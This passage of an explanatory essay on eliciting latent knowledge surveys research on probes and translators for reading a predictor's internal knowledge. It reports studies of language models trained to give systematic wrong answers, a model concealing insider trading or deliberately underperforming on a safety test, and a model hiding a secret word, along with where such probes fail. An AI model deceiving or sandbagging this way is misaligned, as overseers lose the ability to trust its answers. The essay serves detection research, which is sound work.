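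In that case the map itself was doing the computation. A reporter could likewise work out its answers from raw information in the predictor without using anything the predictor had inferred. Most researchers restrict themselves to linear maps, which can only rescale and add up the numbers they receive. This prevents the trivial matches, but it assumes that the network stores its information in a form that linear maps can extract.

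Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use linear maps to test whether two networks solve a task the same way, without first working out how either one solves it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behavior, then check whether a variant resembles its own original more closely than it resembles the other network. The score is 1 if it does so only half the time and 0 if it always does.

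In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. The score was high between networks with the same solution, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting solutions, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on the sentences about John and Mary. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier research on how the models do this task.

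This test is close to what the owner needs, because it distinguishes machines that reach the same answers in different ways. It is also unaffected by harmless relabeling, such as a change in the order of a network's neurons, because a linear map can restore the original order. But the test only compares networks, so developers would need an example of a direct translator to identify another, and they have none for a predictor whose concepts they do not understand.

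#### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two models of the same world are certain to have a translation between them. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different hidden variables.

Suppose that they observe two long series of flips, X₁ and X₂, of the same biased coin. Let A be a hidden variable in Alice's model and B one in Bob's. The theorem has two conditions:

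- Mediation: given A, X₁ and X₂ are independent. If Alice knows the coin's bias, one series gives her no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: Bob can work out B from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. Each series is long enough to reveal the bias.

If both conditions hold exactly, A determines B. By redundancy, B is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given A, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so these two functions are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so B is fixed once A is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

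A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent for the same observations, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in how they label the values. As with a permuted dictionary, this difference is harmless if the translator accounts for it.

The theorem gives some reason to expect that a translator exists for ordinary objects, which leave many independent traces. It is less helpful after an undetectable theft. Suppose the person's variable is whether the diamond is in the vault, and the observations are footage from two cameras. Redundancy then requires the footage from each camera to reveal whether the diamond is there, which tampering prevents. The theorem also assumes that the person and the predictor make the same predictions, but people want a predictor because it predicts better than they do. Even if a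 translator exists, training may not find it.

### Questions unlike those in training

None of these arguments settles how real networks behave. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe could recover the correct answer while a language model was giving a wrong one. They trained models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the text and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared.

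The probes were trained in contexts where the model was truthful and tested in contexts where it was not. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method was an ordinary supervised probe, trained on pairs of "Yes" and "No" versions. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own outputs scored 1.0 in the truthful context (Alice) and 0.2 in the untruthful one (Bob), a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score 0.91 with Bob. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, the probe recovered 75% of the gap.

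This is evidence that training on easy cases can work. Many readings fitted the training answers, including "what the model is about to output", but the probes mostly learned one that stayed close to the truth. They did best in the middle layers, perhaps because the later layers are more involved in producing the output. The test was still easier than the owner's problem, because the researchers knew the right answers and had designed the rules behind Bob's errors.

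Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025) used less artificial cases in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive text, then tested them on cases where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

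They nevertheless considered the probes too weak to be a robust defense. Detecting deception is also different from detecting truth. If the predictor forecasts a convincing image of a diamond that is actually missing, it may not be deceiving anyone, and a probe for deception might find nothing unusual.

Each probe is limited to the question it was trained on, but the owner wants to ask about anything. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in words. Such a model is very close to a reporter and has a similar weakness. Li, Ceballos Arroyo, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that methods of this kind could do well on common tests using only the other model's input text, without any access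 to its internal activity. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information already in the describing model rather than what the other model represented.

A fairer test uses information that the describing model cannot get from the text or from its own training. Karvonen, Chua, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Activation Oracles*. In one task, a model had learned to hint at a secret word but never state it. The describing models could often recover such secrets, even though they had not been trained on the activity of models with this kind of additional training. Training them on a wider range of tasks improved the results, and on four tests the best of them matched or beat earlier methods that use internal activity.

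The secret word is a better stand-in for the missing diamond than most test questions, because the describing model could not have guessed it by predicting what a reader of the text would believe. But the researchers could score the answers only because they had chosen the word themselves.
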